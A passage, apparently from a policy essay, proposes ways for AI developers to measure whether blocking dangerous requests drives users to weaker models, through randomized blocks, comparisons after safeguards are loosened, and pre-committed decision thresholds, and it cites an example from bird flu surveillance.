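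A developer could get a cleaner comparison by introducing a block for randomly chosen groups of users at different times. This would be hard to justify for the most dangerous requests, because it would leave some people unprotected for the sake of an experiment. But companies also loosen their safeguards, as Anthropic did twice in 2026, and this allows another comparison. If suspicious requests on a subject then rise in the guarded model and fall in weaker ones, the old block was probably pushing users to the weaker models.

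It also helps to decide in advance what the company will do with the results. Panjabi describes a case from 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as an emergency. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases, so they advised against alerting the president. A developer could similarly commit to extending a block to its weaker models if, for example, more than a fifth of the blocked accounts turn to those models for the same help.
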